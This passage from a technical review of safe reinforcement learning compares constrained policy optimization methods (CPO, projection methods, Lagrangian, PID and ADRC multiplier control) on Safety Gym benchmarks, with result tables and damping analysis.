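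They recorded the final return, the final cost and the cost rate over all of training. To average over environments, they divided each by the result of PPO trained without a constraint. For the final cost, they compared only the excess over 25, so a violation score of 1 means the same excess as unconstrained PPO.

| | Return, 18 tasks | Violation, 18 tasks | Cost rate, 18 tasks | Return, Doggo | Violation, Doggo | Cost rate, Doggo |
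|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 | 0.688 | 1.513 | 1.029 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.0 | 0.021 | 0.218 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.054 | 0.019 | 0.277 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.552 | 1.065 | 0.878 |

On a task where unconstrained PPO ends at a cost of 125, CPO's violation score of 0.593 corresponds to a final cost of about 84, and TRPO-Lagrangian's score of 0.018 corresponds to about 27. CPO achieved more than twice the return of the multiplier methods by exceeding the cost limit.

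Doggo was the hardest robot for every method. CPO's excess cost was slightly larger than that of PPO, which ignores the cost limit, but about 30% below that of TRPO, the algorithm CPO extends. The multiplier methods kept the violation low but achieved almost no return. The unconstrained runs show that Doggo can learn to walk to its goals, but no method trained it to do so within the limit. With the Point robot, CPO matched PPO's return with 35% of PPO's excess cost.

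Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO and infer that their environments are harder than those in which it had succeeded. This explanation is consistent with CPO's update, which carries nothing over from earlier constraint violations. The multiplier methods also face approximation errors, but they keep raising λ for as long as the measured cost is too high. The lack of a safety margin may also have contributed.

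The violation score ignores shortfalls, so it can give the better score to the method that tracks the limit less closely. With a limit of 25, three seeds that end at costs of 15, 25 and 35 have an average excess of 3.3, while three seeds that all end at 5 have none. The cost rate doesn't measure tracking either, because it averages out oscillations and a lower rate counts as better even far below the limit. The study therefore gives good evidence that CPO overshot, but much weaker evidence that PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian tracked the limit.

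### Long and short violations

A cost of 25 can mean 25 brief contacts with the edges of hazards or one stretch of 25 steps inside a hazard. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that the long stretch is usually more harmful and less informative, because brief contacts teach the agent where the edge is. To tell the two apart, they introduce the expected maximum consecutive cost (EMCC). They divide the longest unbroken run of steps that incur cost in each episode by the episode's length, take the largest value in each batch, and average over batches. In their main tables, they split training into thirds and average only the worst 10% of batches in each third.

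They compared CPO with TRPO-Lagrangian on a task from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, in which a point robot has to circle without leaving a permitted area. They used a cost limit of 25 and three seeds. TRPO-Lagrangian's EMCC was 0.83 in the first third of training and 0.58 in the last third. This means that in its worst early batches, some episodes violated the constraint continuously for more than four fifths of their length. CPO's EMCC was 0.57 and 0.29 over the same periods. CPO also had a lower cost rate (0.05 against 0.17) and ended at a cost of 13, against 75 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

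This reverses the 2019 ranking. The different tasks, smaller networks and different multiplier settings may explain the reversal, but it could also be chance, since there were only three seeds. On the Point robot's goal task, CPO again had the lower EMCC, but its final cost was 42.6, against 27.1 for TRPO-Lagrangian. Neither method earned a positive return on that task, so these results are weak evidence of how the methods balance return and cost.

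EMCC can distinguish runs with equal cost rates. On a small task in which an agent tries to get as close as possible to the center of a forbidden circle, CPO and an algorithm that constrains the worst half of episodes both had a cost rate of 0.11, but in the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and the other algorithm's was 0.50.

A method can have a low EMCC and still exceed the cost limit. On three versions of the circle task, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC late in training because it took the shortest route through the forbidden area. Its final cost was about 9, against a limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC alongside the cost curve. EMCC also depends on the number of episodes in a batch, since the maximum of ten episodes tends to be higher than that of one. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected at least ten episodes per batch, while the algorithms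 that reuse old data collected one.

### Projection methods: PCPO, FOCOPS and CUP

Projection-based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO, 2020) splits CPO's update in two. It first takes the full TRPO step towards higher return, then moves to the nearest point where the predicted cost is within the limit. In the two-weight example with a current cost of 40, the first step is (+0.6, +0.8) and the projection changes it to (−1.5, +0.8). This lowers the predicted cost to 25 and reduces the predicted return by 1.3, whereas CPO's recovery step lowers the predicted cost only to 30 and reduces the predicted return by 3. PCPO needs no separate recovery mode, but its combined step has a length of 1.7 and so ends outside the trust region, where the predictions are less reliable. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) uses the same abbreviation for a different method.

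First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS, 2020) avoids the matrix H. It solves for the best action probabilities in each state without considering the network, then trains the network to match them. This brings back a multiplier that training adjusts gradually. *CAPSULE* (2026) describes FOCOPS as simple and often more sample-efficient, but still prone to instability. Constrained Update Projection (CUP, 2022) also uses only first derivatives and projects each update onto the policies with an acceptable predicted cost. It bases its predictions on newer performance bounds, which suit the smoothed advantage estimates used in practice.

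OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a page of benchmark results, gives final costs for all of these methods on Safety Gymnasium after 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25. Unlike the 2019 scores, these costs also show how far a method falls below the limit. The table averages the costs over eight navigation tasks, which resemble those of Safety Gym, and six tasks in which a robot should run without exceeding a speed limit. The ranges give the lowest and highest costs among the tasks.

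| | Navigation: average | Navigation: range | Speed limit: average | Speed limit: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 40.1 | 28.8 to 48.9 | 12.1 | 0.2 to 21.9 |
| PCPO | 42.8 | 23.0 to 51.9 | 13.6 | 0.2 to 19.1 |
| FOCOPS | 33.7 | 17.9 to 46.8 | 13.3 | 2.4 to 29.8 |
| CUP | 78.6 | 19.0 to 173.7 | 13.9 | 4.3 to 24.7 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 28.7 | 20.4 to 40.0 | 22.8 | 9.0 to 59.6 |

CPO finished above the limit on all eight navigation tasks and below it on all six speed tasks. Its average cost over the 14 tasks is 28.1, only 3.1 above the limit, because errors of about +15 on navigation and −13 on speed partly cancel. The projection methods show the same pattern, so none of them fixed CPO's tracking error. TRPO-Lagrangian came closest to the limit on navigation. Its average on the speed tasks is close to the limit only because one task, a simulated humanoid, ended at 59.6, while the other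 five average 15.4.

### GUARD and a limit of zero

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested CPO, PCPO and several multiplier and action-correcting methods on a wider range of robots, including arms, a drone and a humanoid. All methods used the same TRPO base and network size, which makes the comparison fairer than one between separate implementations. CPO, PCPO and the multiplier methods had difficulty reaching the cost limit of zero. CPO and PCPO kept most of the return of unconstrained TRPO but failed to control cost on complex robots. The multiplier methods reduced cost the most but lost more return, much as they did on Safety Gym.

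A limit of zero favors this outcome. Cost can't be negative, so it can't undershoot the limit, and the integral update can raise λ but never lower it. The penalty therefore grows for as long as any violation occurs. GUARD thus measures how well methods suppress a cost, not how well they hold it at a nonzero target.

PCPO's projection had mixed effects in these tests. It made the drone much safer but reduced its return. On several other robots it led to slightly higher costs than CPO, and on a six-jointed arm it reduced the return without making the robot safer.

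### Trust regions that exclude unsafe policies

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) write in *Embedding Safety into RL* that CPO in practice tends to oscillate around the limit with high overshoot. They attribute this to CPO's noisy estimates of the cost advantage and to the limit having no influence on an update until the policy is close to it. The first row of the two-weight example shows the second problem, since CPO moves toward the limit at full speed at a cost of 10.

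C-TRPO changes the shape of the trust region by adding a barrier term to the KL divergence. The barrier grows as the predicted cost approaches the limit and is infinite beyond it, so a step that raises the cost uses up more of the trust region when little margin remains. With the barrier used in the paper, a small step can raise the cost by at most about √(2δm/β), where m is the remaining margin and β is the weight on the barrier. Cutting the margin to a quarter therefore halves this maximum rise. As β approaches zero, C-TRPO becomes CPO.

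Milosevic and colleagues prove that an idealized version of their algorithm, with exact costs and infinitely small steps, never leaves the safe set if it starts there. With estimated costs, the real algorithm can leave it, and then it takes recovery steps like CPO's. It resumes maximizing return only once the cost has fallen to 80% of the limit, or 20 if the limit is 25, which keeps it from crossing back and forth over the limit.

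They compared ten methods on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and 10 million steps each. They measured safety during training by cost regret, the sum of all excesses over the limit. Excess at one update can't cancel against a shortfall at another, so cost regret captures the part of an oscillation above the limit. C-TRPO finished within the limit with a return close to the best, while CPO and CUP finished above it. TRPO-Lagrangian also finished within the limit, but with notably higher regret because it had oscillated more during training. FOCOPS and CUP likewise combined good returns with high regret. PCPO's regret was about as low as C-TRPO's, but it was more conservative.

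C-TRPO thus came closer than CPO to holding the limit during training, but its regret was not zero. Milosevic and colleagues attribute the improvement to slower and less frequent oscillations. Both of C-TRPO's mechanisms keep the policy some distance below the limit, which is sensible for safety but would be a drawback for an agent that has to reach a level exactly.

### Recovery without losing the task

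CPO's recovery step can also do lasting damage to the return. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives a small example with a cost limit of zero. An agent can enter a second state where one action safely earns a reward and another is dangerous. At first it sometimes takes the dangerous action. The quickest way to cut the cost is to stop entering the second state, and CPO's updates never increase the probability of entering it again, so the agent becomes safe but never learns to collect the reward.

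To remedy this, they require only a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction that the trust region allows. A fraction of 1 gives CPO's behavior. In the two-weight example, with a fraction of 0.7 and a current cost of 40, the step lowers the cost by 7 and the return by 1.5, instead of 10 and 3. In theory, for problems with finitely many states and exact updates, any fraction below 1 leads to the lowest possible cost and then to the best return at that cost.

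Wagner and colleagues also report that CPO with a limit of zero often ends with a low cost and a poor return. Zhao and colleagues used the same limit but found a high return with too much cost on complex robots. Whether CPO ends with a low cost or a high return evidently depends on the tasks and settings. SB-TRPO doesn't address violations of the limit during training, because Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place in simulation, where violations do no harm.

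Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, return to multipliers but keep CPO's immediate reaction to violations. They object to the amount of computation trust-region methods need and to the delay of the integral update. Their method trains with PPO's clipped objective and penalizes cost with an effective weight of λ + αw·max(0, violation), where the constant α sets the strength of the correction and w is roughly 1 divided by the squared length of the cost gradient. The correction is weaker where the cost changes steeply with the policy's parameters, because a small step is enough to get back to the limit.

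Two of their measures are how long a method takes to return within the limit during training and how often it exceeds the limit. They report faster recovery than multiplier and penalty methods on navigation and locomotion tasks. But the correction begins only after a violation, so it shortens violations but does not prevent them. It is also zero below the limit, so an agent that has overcorrected must still wait for the integral update to lower λ.

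## PID control of the Lagrange multiplier

A multiplier rule can respond immediately to a new violation and still account for earlier ones if λ has separate terms for current and past violations. Stooke and colleagues built such a rule from PID control, a standard engineering method for holding a measured quantity, such as a car's speed, at a set level. A PID controller adds three terms. The proportional term depends on the current error, the integral term on the sum of past errors, and the derivative term on how fast the measurement is changing.

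In constrained learning, the controller measures the cost, compares it with the limit, and adjusts λ in response. It has no model of how the policy update works. The standard λ update uses only the integral term, which is why λ trails the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Stooke and colleagues add that the pressure on cost changes as the robot learns to earn reward, so λ would have to keep changing even if it started at the correct value.

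### The update, line by line

After each batch of episodes, the controller receives the average cost J_C and computes:

Δ ← J_C − d

∂ ← max(0, J_C − J_prev)

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

λ ← max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

J_prev ← J_C

The first line is the current violation, which is negative when the cost is below the limit. The second is the increase in cost since the previous batch, or zero if the cost fell, so the derivative term resists only increases.

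The third line adds the violation to a running sum, I, which can't go below zero. Without that floor, if a robot's cost were 5 for ten batches under a limit of 25, I could fall to −200, and later violations would have to add up to 200 before I could rise above zero. The fourth line multiplies the three quantities by the gains K_P, K_I and K_D and adds the results. The total can be negative when the cost is well below the limit, so λ also needs a floor at zero. With K_P and K_D at zero, the rule is the standard update.

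In the earlier example of the standard update, λ went from 0.50 to 0.90 after a batch with a cost of 65, then to 0.80 after a batch with a cost of 15. Suppose the PID gains are K_P = 0.02, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.01, the sum I starts at 50, and the previous batch had a cost of 45. At a cost of 65, the proportional, integral and derivative terms are 0.80, 0.90 and 0.20, so λ is 1.90. At a cost of 15, they are −0.20, 0.80 and 0, so λ drops to 0.60. Compared with the standard update, the PID rule raises λ more during the violation and lowers it further once the violation is over.

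Stooke and colleagues combined this controller with PPO. They used separate critics for reward and cost because a single critic for the combined signal would be out of date whenever λ changed rapidly. They also divided the policy's objective by 1 + λ, as OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian does, because a large λ would otherwise cause policy steps big enough to destabilize learning. This division gives the cost gradient the weight u = λ/(1 + λ) and the reward gradient the weight 1 − u.

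This division also weakens the controller's effect as λ grows. A small increase in λ raises u by 1/(1 + λ)² times that increase, a factor of 1 at λ = 0, 1/4 at λ = 1 and 1/100 at λ = 9. Gains that suit a task with a low correct multiplier can therefore be far too weak for a task with a high one.

### How the proportional term damps oscillation

In continuous time, the proportional term adds the rate of change of the violation to the multiplier's equation, which becomes λ̇ = αg + βġ, where β is the strength of the new term. Repeating Platt and Barr's derivation then gives:

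ẍ + (A + β∇g∇gᵀ)ẋ + αg∇g = 0

The new matrix β∇g∇gᵀ adds friction to every motion that changes the cost and never removes any. In the one-variable model, where the cost x otherwise oscillates forever, the equation becomes:

ẍ + βẋ + α(x − d) = 0

The gain β provides the damping that the missing curvature k would have provided, so the threshold for settling without oscillation is again 2√α, or 0.2 for α = 0.01. Damping of exactly this strength is called critical. The table shows what happens when training starts with the cost at its limit of 25 and λ at 0.

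| β | Highest cost | Lowest cost afterwards | Updates until the cost stays within 0.5 of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 15 | never |
| 0.05 | 32.1 | 21.8 | 118 |
| 0.2 | 28.7 | 25 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 26.2 | 25 | 75 |

Raising β beyond critical damping further reduces the first overshoot but slows the cost's return to the limit. The proportional term is zero at the limit, so the integral term must eventually supply the whole correct λ of 1. This requires the signed violations to add up to 1/α, or 100, for any β, and a larger β spreads them over more updates. Dropping the integral term would be worse, because the cost would settle where the proportional term alone equals 1, which is 5 above the limit at β = 0.2.

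The proportional term also helps if the return curves upward, which makes the curvature k from the earlier model negative and causes the swings to grow. The swings shrink again if β is larger than |k|. However, β also has an upper bound because the updates are discrete. With a policy step size of 1, the model becomes unstable when β reaches about 2, because each correction is then twice the error and moves the cost equally far to the other side of the limit.

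If a derivative term of strength γ resists falls in cost as well as rises, it changes the equation to (1 + γ)ẍ + βẋ + α(x − d) = 0 and so acts like extra mass. At γ = 3 and β = 0, the first overshoot is 5 instead of 10, but each cycle takes twice as long and the oscillations never die out. Critical damping at γ = 3 requires a β of 0.4 instead of 0.2.

The older way to add friction is the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic penalty (c/2)g² to the function being minimized. Its damping matrix contains c∇g∇gᵀ, which has the same effect as the proportional term, and cg∇²g, which can reduce friction. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that for equality constraints, this method and the rule of Stooke and colleagues produce exactly the same sequence of x. Stooke and colleagues count the absence of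 the cg∇²g term as an advantage of their rule, but the term is inside A, because A contains λ and λ now includes βg.

The equivalence gives PI control the convergence guarantees of the augmented Lagrangian, but only if each multiplier update is paired with a single gradient step on x. Stooke and colleagues' PPO takes eight gradient steps per multiplier update, so the guarantees don't apply. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien also show that a larger proportional gain reduces oscillation but can make the problem ill-conditioned. The objective becomes so steep in the directions that change the constraint that a step size small enough for those directions is too small for the others.

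### The Safety Gym experiments

Safety Gym names its environments by robot, task and difficulty, so in DoggoButton1 the four-legged Doggo presses buttons at the easier level. Each batch contained about 13,300 steps, and λ changed once per batch. Such small batches give noisy cost estimates, so the proportional term used a running average in which each new measurement had a weight of 5%. The term therefore reflected roughly the last 20 batches and reacted much more slowly than the formula suggests.

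With the standard update, the cost oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly, in most Safety Gym environments. Stooke and colleagues ran DoggoButton1 with K_I = 0.01 at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Costs and returns oscillated, and adding a proportional gain of 1 damped the oscillations while keeping returns good. Unconstrained PPO far exceeded all the limits in the study, so the controller had to reduce the cost to meet them.

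On DoggoGoal2, where Doggo walks to goals among more hazards, they set the limit at 50 and varied K_I over several orders of magnitude, with four runs per setting. Under the standard update, raising K_I made the oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, as the one-variable model predicts, but the highest values also reduced the return. With a K_P of 0.25 or 1, most oscillations shrank to the level of the noise for any K_I above 0.0001, and returns were relatively high for any K_I below 0.1. With the proportional term, K_I can therefore be off by a large factor and still give a usable result.

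To compare safety with return, they added up all excesses over the limit during training, much as Milosevic and colleagues later did with cost regret. PI control reached combinations of high return and low total excess that integral control alone did not reach at any value of K_I. It also lowered the total excess on PointGoal1, CarButton1 and DoggoButton1 whenever K_I was below 0.1. Above that value, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference. The total leaves out shortfalls, so it can't show whether the damped runs settled at the limit or below it.

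A very high integral gain removes oscillation but lowers return because it makes λ act almost like a switch. On DoggoButton1 with a cost limit of 200, Stooke and colleagues compared the standard update at K_I = 0.1 with both the standard update and PI control at K_I = 0.001. At the high gain, the weight on cost, u, jumped between its extremes throughout the first 500 batches. When u is near 1, the policy update almost ignores reward, and when it is near 0, it almost ignores cost. Alternating between these extremes kept the average cost under control, but the reward and cost updates interrupted each other, and the robot ended with a lower return. Under PI control, u stayed relatively steady, which let the robot learn from reward in every batch.

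On DoggoButton1, adding the derivative term to either the standard update or PI control removed the remaining overshoot. It also slowed the cost's approach to the limit, which would give a human supervisor more time to step in. Stooke and colleagues then raised the limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 on PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 on CarButton1. With the derivative term, the cost rose more gradually to the new limit and overshot it less. The derivative term was even more sensitive to noise, so it too used a running average. It also compared costs 15 batches apart, because the difference between two consecutive estimates is mostly noise.

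### Rewards on a different scale

Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change which policy is best, but it makes the correct λ ten times as large. To get the same training behavior, an engineer would also have to multiply the initial λ and all three gains by 10. In Stooke and colleagues' tests, K_I = 0.1 with rewards multiplied by 10 produced the same dynamics as K_I = 0.01 with the original rewards and K_I = 0.001 with rewards divided by 10. The balance between reward and cost can also shift within a single run as the robot improves.

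Their solution is to rescale the cost gradient so that it has the same length as the reward gradient. The policy then follows:

(1 − u)∇J − uσ∇J_C, where σ = ‖∇J‖/‖∇J_C‖

At a solution where the limit binds, the two weighted gradients must cancel. The rescaled gradients have equal length, so their weights must also be equal, which gives u = ½ and λ = 1. This holds at any reward scale, so 1 is a natural starting value for λ. Having the solution at λ = 1 also keeps the controller near a point where the effect of λ on u is known, which removes the problem caused by dividing by 1 + λ.

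On PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, Stooke and colleagues scaled the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10 and used the same PI gains each time. Without the rescaling, the three runs behaved very differently, and at the largest reward scale λ had not settled when training ended. With the rescaling, the curves for cost, return and λ were nearly identical. Further tests with the standard update, including some on DoggoGoal2, gave similar results. An alternative that measured how far each gradient would move the policy in KL divergence also worked, but less consistently. The main experiments used neither form of rescaling, so the benefits of PI control don't depend on it.

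### Other implementations and other networks

OmniSafe's *Case Study* compares PPO-Lagrangian with CPPOPID, the library's version of the PID method, on four tasks with five seeds and 10 million steps each. PPO-Lagrangian oscillated strongly and had large maximum violations, which CPPOPID markedly reduced. The comparison pools the costs of all episodes and discards points more than three standard deviations from the mean. This filter removes some of the extremes, and its cutoff is wider for the method with the wider spread. The result is good evidence that CPPOPID has smaller peaks, but we can't tell from pooled costs whether a run settled at its limit.

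*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) reports signed errors from outside reinforcement learning, for an image classifier whose layers could each keep at most 30% of their connections. With the standard update, the layers ended 5.2 to 27.8 percentage points below the limit, which wasted capacity. With PI control, they ended between 1.7 points below and 0.1 points above it, and accuracy on new images rose from 84.1% to 86.2%. The same proportional gain worked for every layer.

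With a single limit for the whole network, raising the gain steadily reduced the overshoot into excessive sparsity, until the network failed to get down to 30%. The gain thus controls which side of the limit training ends on, at least within a fixed number of updates. Sohrabi and colleagues also explain why momentum, a common way to speed up neural network training, makes a multiplier oscillate more. Ordinary positive momentum is equivalent to a negative proportional gain, so λ rises faster while the violation is shrinking.

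In a test where a classifier had to give positive predictions at the same rate to every demographic group, an unsmoothed proportional term amplified the measurement noise and made the multipliers unstable. A heavy running average fixed this. Measurements in reinforcement learning are noisier than in most supervised tasks, and smoothing them brings back some of the delay that the proportional term is meant to remove.

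### Several constraints at once

The PID rule has three gains where the standard update has one, and Belouadah and colleagues name the extra tuning as its main drawback. Stooke and colleagues found that wide ranges of gains worked, but they only tested tasks with a single limit. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *LOCU*, repeated the test with three limits. A simulated ball had to roll around a circle without leaving a marked region, exceeding a maximum speed or dropping below 60% of that speed. They tested all 30 combinations of two values of K_P (0.25 and 1), five of K_I (from 0.0001 to 1) and three of K_D (0.01, 0.1 and 1), with five seeds each. Only a narrow range of gains, such as K_I = 0.001, tracked the limits with relative stability.

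Each of Lim and Yoo's learning curves averages all runs that share one gain value. The curve for one value of K_I combines 30 runs with different settings of K_P and K_D, so a few bad combinations can make it look unstable. The sweep also covers only one task and uses a variant of PPO that adjusts the constraint gradients to reduce conflicts between them. In a separate test with two limits, PPO with PID multipliers failed to follow the circle reliably. Lim and Yoo used only the TRPO versions of the PID method in later tests, so some of the instability may come from PPO.

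The one-variable model suggests why a good gain is harder to find with several constraints. Suppose two constraints have the same gains and each depends linearly on two variables. Their gradients have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9. The motion then splits into two independent oscillators. Along the direction the gradients share, both controllers push together, and critical damping requires β = 0.15. Along the direction in which they differ, the pushes nearly cancel, and critical damping requires β = 0.63. No single gain critically damps both oscillators. At β = 0.2, for example, the cost along the shared direction returns slowly while the difference between the constraints keeps oscillating.

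### Convergence theory for PID

Stooke and colleagues left a rigorous analysis of their three terms for later work. *SPPID* (Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues, 2026) provides one for continuous time and exact gradients. It applies all three terms to equality constraints, g = 0, but only the proportional and integral terms to inequality constraints, g ≤ 0. Its controller for inequality constraints also clears the accumulated integral when the multiplier reaches zero, which is a more gradual version of the floor on I.

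Their most general result assumes that the minimized objective and the limits are convex, that any equality constraints are linear, and that some point satisfies the equalities and lies strictly inside every limit. Under these conditions, x and the multipliers approach the set of optimal solutions from any starting point, for any positive proportional and integral gains. The one-variable model with a proportional term satisfies these conditions. Without that term, the theorem does not apply, and the model circles forever.

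Exponential convergence from any starting point requires stronger assumptions. For linear equality constraints, the objective must be smooth and strongly convex (curving upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere), and the constraints must be independent. Any positive integral gain then suffices, even without the proportional and derivative terms, because the objective's curvature already damps the dynamics. A larger derivative gain lowers the guaranteed convergence rate. For nonlinear equality constraints, Centorrino and colleagues prove exponential convergence only from points near a solution, and the proportional gain must exceed a threshold that depends on the curvature there.

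With several constraints, the derivative term also brings their oscillation frequencies closer together. If one constraint responds ten times as strongly as another to a change in x, their oscillations differ in frequency by a factor of 10. In a simple example with a quadratic objective, a derivative gain of 1 reduces this factor to 1.4. Closer frequencies permit larger steps, because the step size must be small enough for the fastest oscillation. In simulations with a fixed step size, runs that diverged without a derivative term converged once the derivative gain was large enough.

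It is not known whether such a scheme can work for inequality constraints. The derivative term makes the multiplier depend on the speed of x, which in turn depends on the multiplier, and keeping the multiplier at or above zero makes this loop nonsmooth. The full PID rule that Stooke and colleagues apply to a cost limit therefore has no convergence proof, even for convex problems. Neural policies are even further from the theory's assumptions because their optimization problems are not convex and their costs cannot be measured exactly.

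The theorems also assume a fixed problem, but the correct λ keeps changing while a robot is learning. Suppose that in the one-variable model the correct λ rises by 0.02 per update because the robot is learning to run faster. The multiplier can rise this fast only if α(x − d) equals 0.02, so at α = 0.01 the cost stays 2 above the limit while the rise continues. The proportional and derivative terms don't change this error, and a larger integral gain reduces it but risks the switching that reduced Doggo's return. The controller in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), whose general form includes both PID and the standard update, instead estimates such disturbances and compensates for them.

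## Disturbance estimation and quadratic penalties as remedies

PID control reacts to the measured cost without modelling what changes it. Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which Han introduced in 1998, adds a running estimate of everything except λ that affects the cost. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* applies this idea to the multiplier and replaces the fixed limit with a target that moves gradually towards that limit. Other researchers add a quadratic penalty to the policy's objective. This penalty acts on a violation before λ has time to change.

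### A moving target and an observer

Early in training the cost is often far above the limit. A controller that tries to close the whole gap at once raises λ abruptly and overshoots. ADRC follows a reference path r instead, which starts at the current cost, with its current rate of change, and obeys:

r̈ = −2cṙ − c²(r − d)

This is the equation of a critically damped spring, so r approaches the limit d without oscillating, at a speed set by c. If the cost starts steady at 65, with a limit of 25 and c = 0.1, it falls to about 54 after 10 updates, 41 after 20 and 33 after 30.

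The observer relies on a simple model of the cost x:

ẍ = f − λ

Here λ pushes down on the cost's acceleration, and f stands for everything else that affects it, such as the robot learning to move faster. If λ is 0.5 and the cost is nevertheless accelerating by 0.1, then f must be 0.6. The observer keeps an estimate f̂ and moves it towards f at a rate ω. It needs only λ and the cost's rate of change to do this. The multiplier is then:

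λ = k₁(x − r) + k₂(ẋ − ṙ) + f̂ − r̈

The first two terms pull the cost back to the path, f̂ cancels the estimated disturbance, and r̈ supplies the acceleration that the path itself requires. Substituting the observer's equation for f̂ gives:

λ = (k₁ + ωk₂)(x − r) + (k₂ + ω)(ẋ − ṙ) + ωk₁∫(x − r)dt − r̈

These are a proportional, a derivative and an integral term. With r fixed at d and ω constant, the formula is exactly the PID rule, so the observer is a particular way of choosing PID gains. It doesn't remove the error caused by steady drift, either. When the correct λ rises by 0.02 per update, the cost stays 0.02/(ωk₁) above the target. At k₁ = 0.1 and ω = 1, this error is 0.2, compared with 2 for an integral gain of 0.01, but a PID controller with an integral gain of 0.1 would have the same error of 0.2.

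### ADRC during training

The experiments cover three robots (Car, the faster Racecar and the four-legged Ant) on four Safety Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25, five seeds and 4 million steps per run. The violation rate is the share of training episodes whose cost exceeds this limit. The table gives the results for PPO on two tasks.

| | Violation rate | Average cost | Average excess | Average shortfall |
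|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush, standard update | 68% | 43.4 | 21.5 | 3.1 |
| CarPush, PID | 62% | 33.7 | 12.4 | 3.7 |
| CarPush, ADRC | 42% | 29.2 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| RacecarGoal, standard update | 81% | 54.2 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| RacecarGoal, PID | 72% | 49.0 | 27.1 | 3.1 |
| RacecarGoal, ADRC | 47% | 30.1 | 12.3 | 7.2 |

The ADRC study reports the first three columns. It defines the excess as an average over violating episodes, but its figures are consistent only if the average covers all episodes. The average cost then equals 25 plus the average excess minus the average shortfall, which gives the last column.

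On RacecarGoal, ADRC more than halved the excess, and the mean absolute error fell from 30.2 with PID to 19.5. On CarPush, the excess hardly changed and the shortfall doubled, so the mean absolute error rose from 16.1 to 19.2. ADRC broke the limit less often than PID on CarPush but tracked it less closely. ADRC's violation rate also varied widely across seeds, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points on CarPush and 22 on RacecarGoal.

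In several other cases, ADRC's average cost was below the limit. With TRPO on RacecarGoal it was 22.0, compared with 30.9 for PID and 43.7 for the standard update. With PPO on CarCircle it was 18.9, compared with 31.2 for PID and 33.5 for the standard update. On AntCircle, where PPO stayed below the limit with every multiplier rule, ADRC's average cost was 3.2 and PID's was 13.0. These low costs are good for safety, but they are tracking errors of −3, −6 and −22. The derivative term may contribute to these errors because it ignores falls in cost, so random fluctuations raise the penalty on average. The integral term can offset this only until it reaches its floor of zero.

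ADRC made little difference in some runs with TD3, an algorithm that also learns from stored past experience. On RacecarGoal, the violation rate was 75% with the standard update, 73% with PID and 71% with ADRC, and the average cost fell only from 42.6 to 39.7. On CarButton, TD3 exceeded the limit in about 99% of episodes under all three rules, with average costs between 76 and 87. A better multiplier rule probably can't fix this, since the policy seems to respond too weakly to the penalty.

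The final policies' results follow a similar pattern to the training averages. On Swimmer, where a robot must swim without exceeding a speed limit, the policies scored as follows.

| | Reward | Average cost | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with PID | 30.1 | 22.4 | 28% |
| PPO with ADRC | 29.4 | 16.8 | 14% |
| TRPO with PID | 28.7 | 21.3 | 38% |
| TRPO with ADRC | 36.3 | 19.0 | 12% |

ADRC exceeded the limit less often with both algorithms, but PID's average cost was closer to 25. On HalfCheetah, another speed-limit task, adding ADRC to Tessler and colleagues' method lowered the final cost from 15.0 to 10.2 and the reward from 2,297 to 1,642. The cost was already below the limit, so reducing it further did not help satisfy the constraint. Part of the lost reward may be due to chance, since there were only three seeds and the spread was large.

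### Unequal gains

In the comparison, PID and ADRC had the same nominal settings, 0.1 for the proportional gain and 0.01 for the derivative gain. In ADRC these are k₁ and k₂, and the effective gains also depend on ω. During training, the algorithm computes a minimum ω based on how abruptly the measured cost has changed so far. If it estimates that f changes by 0.2 for each unit of cost, ω must exceed 10. At ω = 10, ADRC's effective gains are K_P = 0.2, K_I = 1 and K_D = 10, whereas the PID baseline had 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01.

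The baseline's gains are also a poor choice under the study's own model, in which PID settles only if K_P × K_D is larger than K_I. The baseline's product is ten times too small, and raising K_D above 0.1 would satisfy the condition. The only test of PID gains varied K_D with PPO. On CarPush, raising K_D from 0.01 to 1 cut the violation rate from 67% to 51%, but the average cost stayed at about 35 because the violations became larger. On CarButton, almost every episode broke the limit at all three values of K_D tested.

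The ADRC study varied three of ADRC's parameters on two tasks with two base algorithms. It presents ADRC as a way to avoid manual tuning, but on CarPush with PPO, setting k₁ = 1 led to violations in 86% of episodes, compared with 46% for the standard update in the same test. Raising c from 0.05 to 0.25 in equal steps gave violation rates of 45%, 16%, 57%, 12% and 34%. These jumps look more like chance differences between runs than an effect of c.

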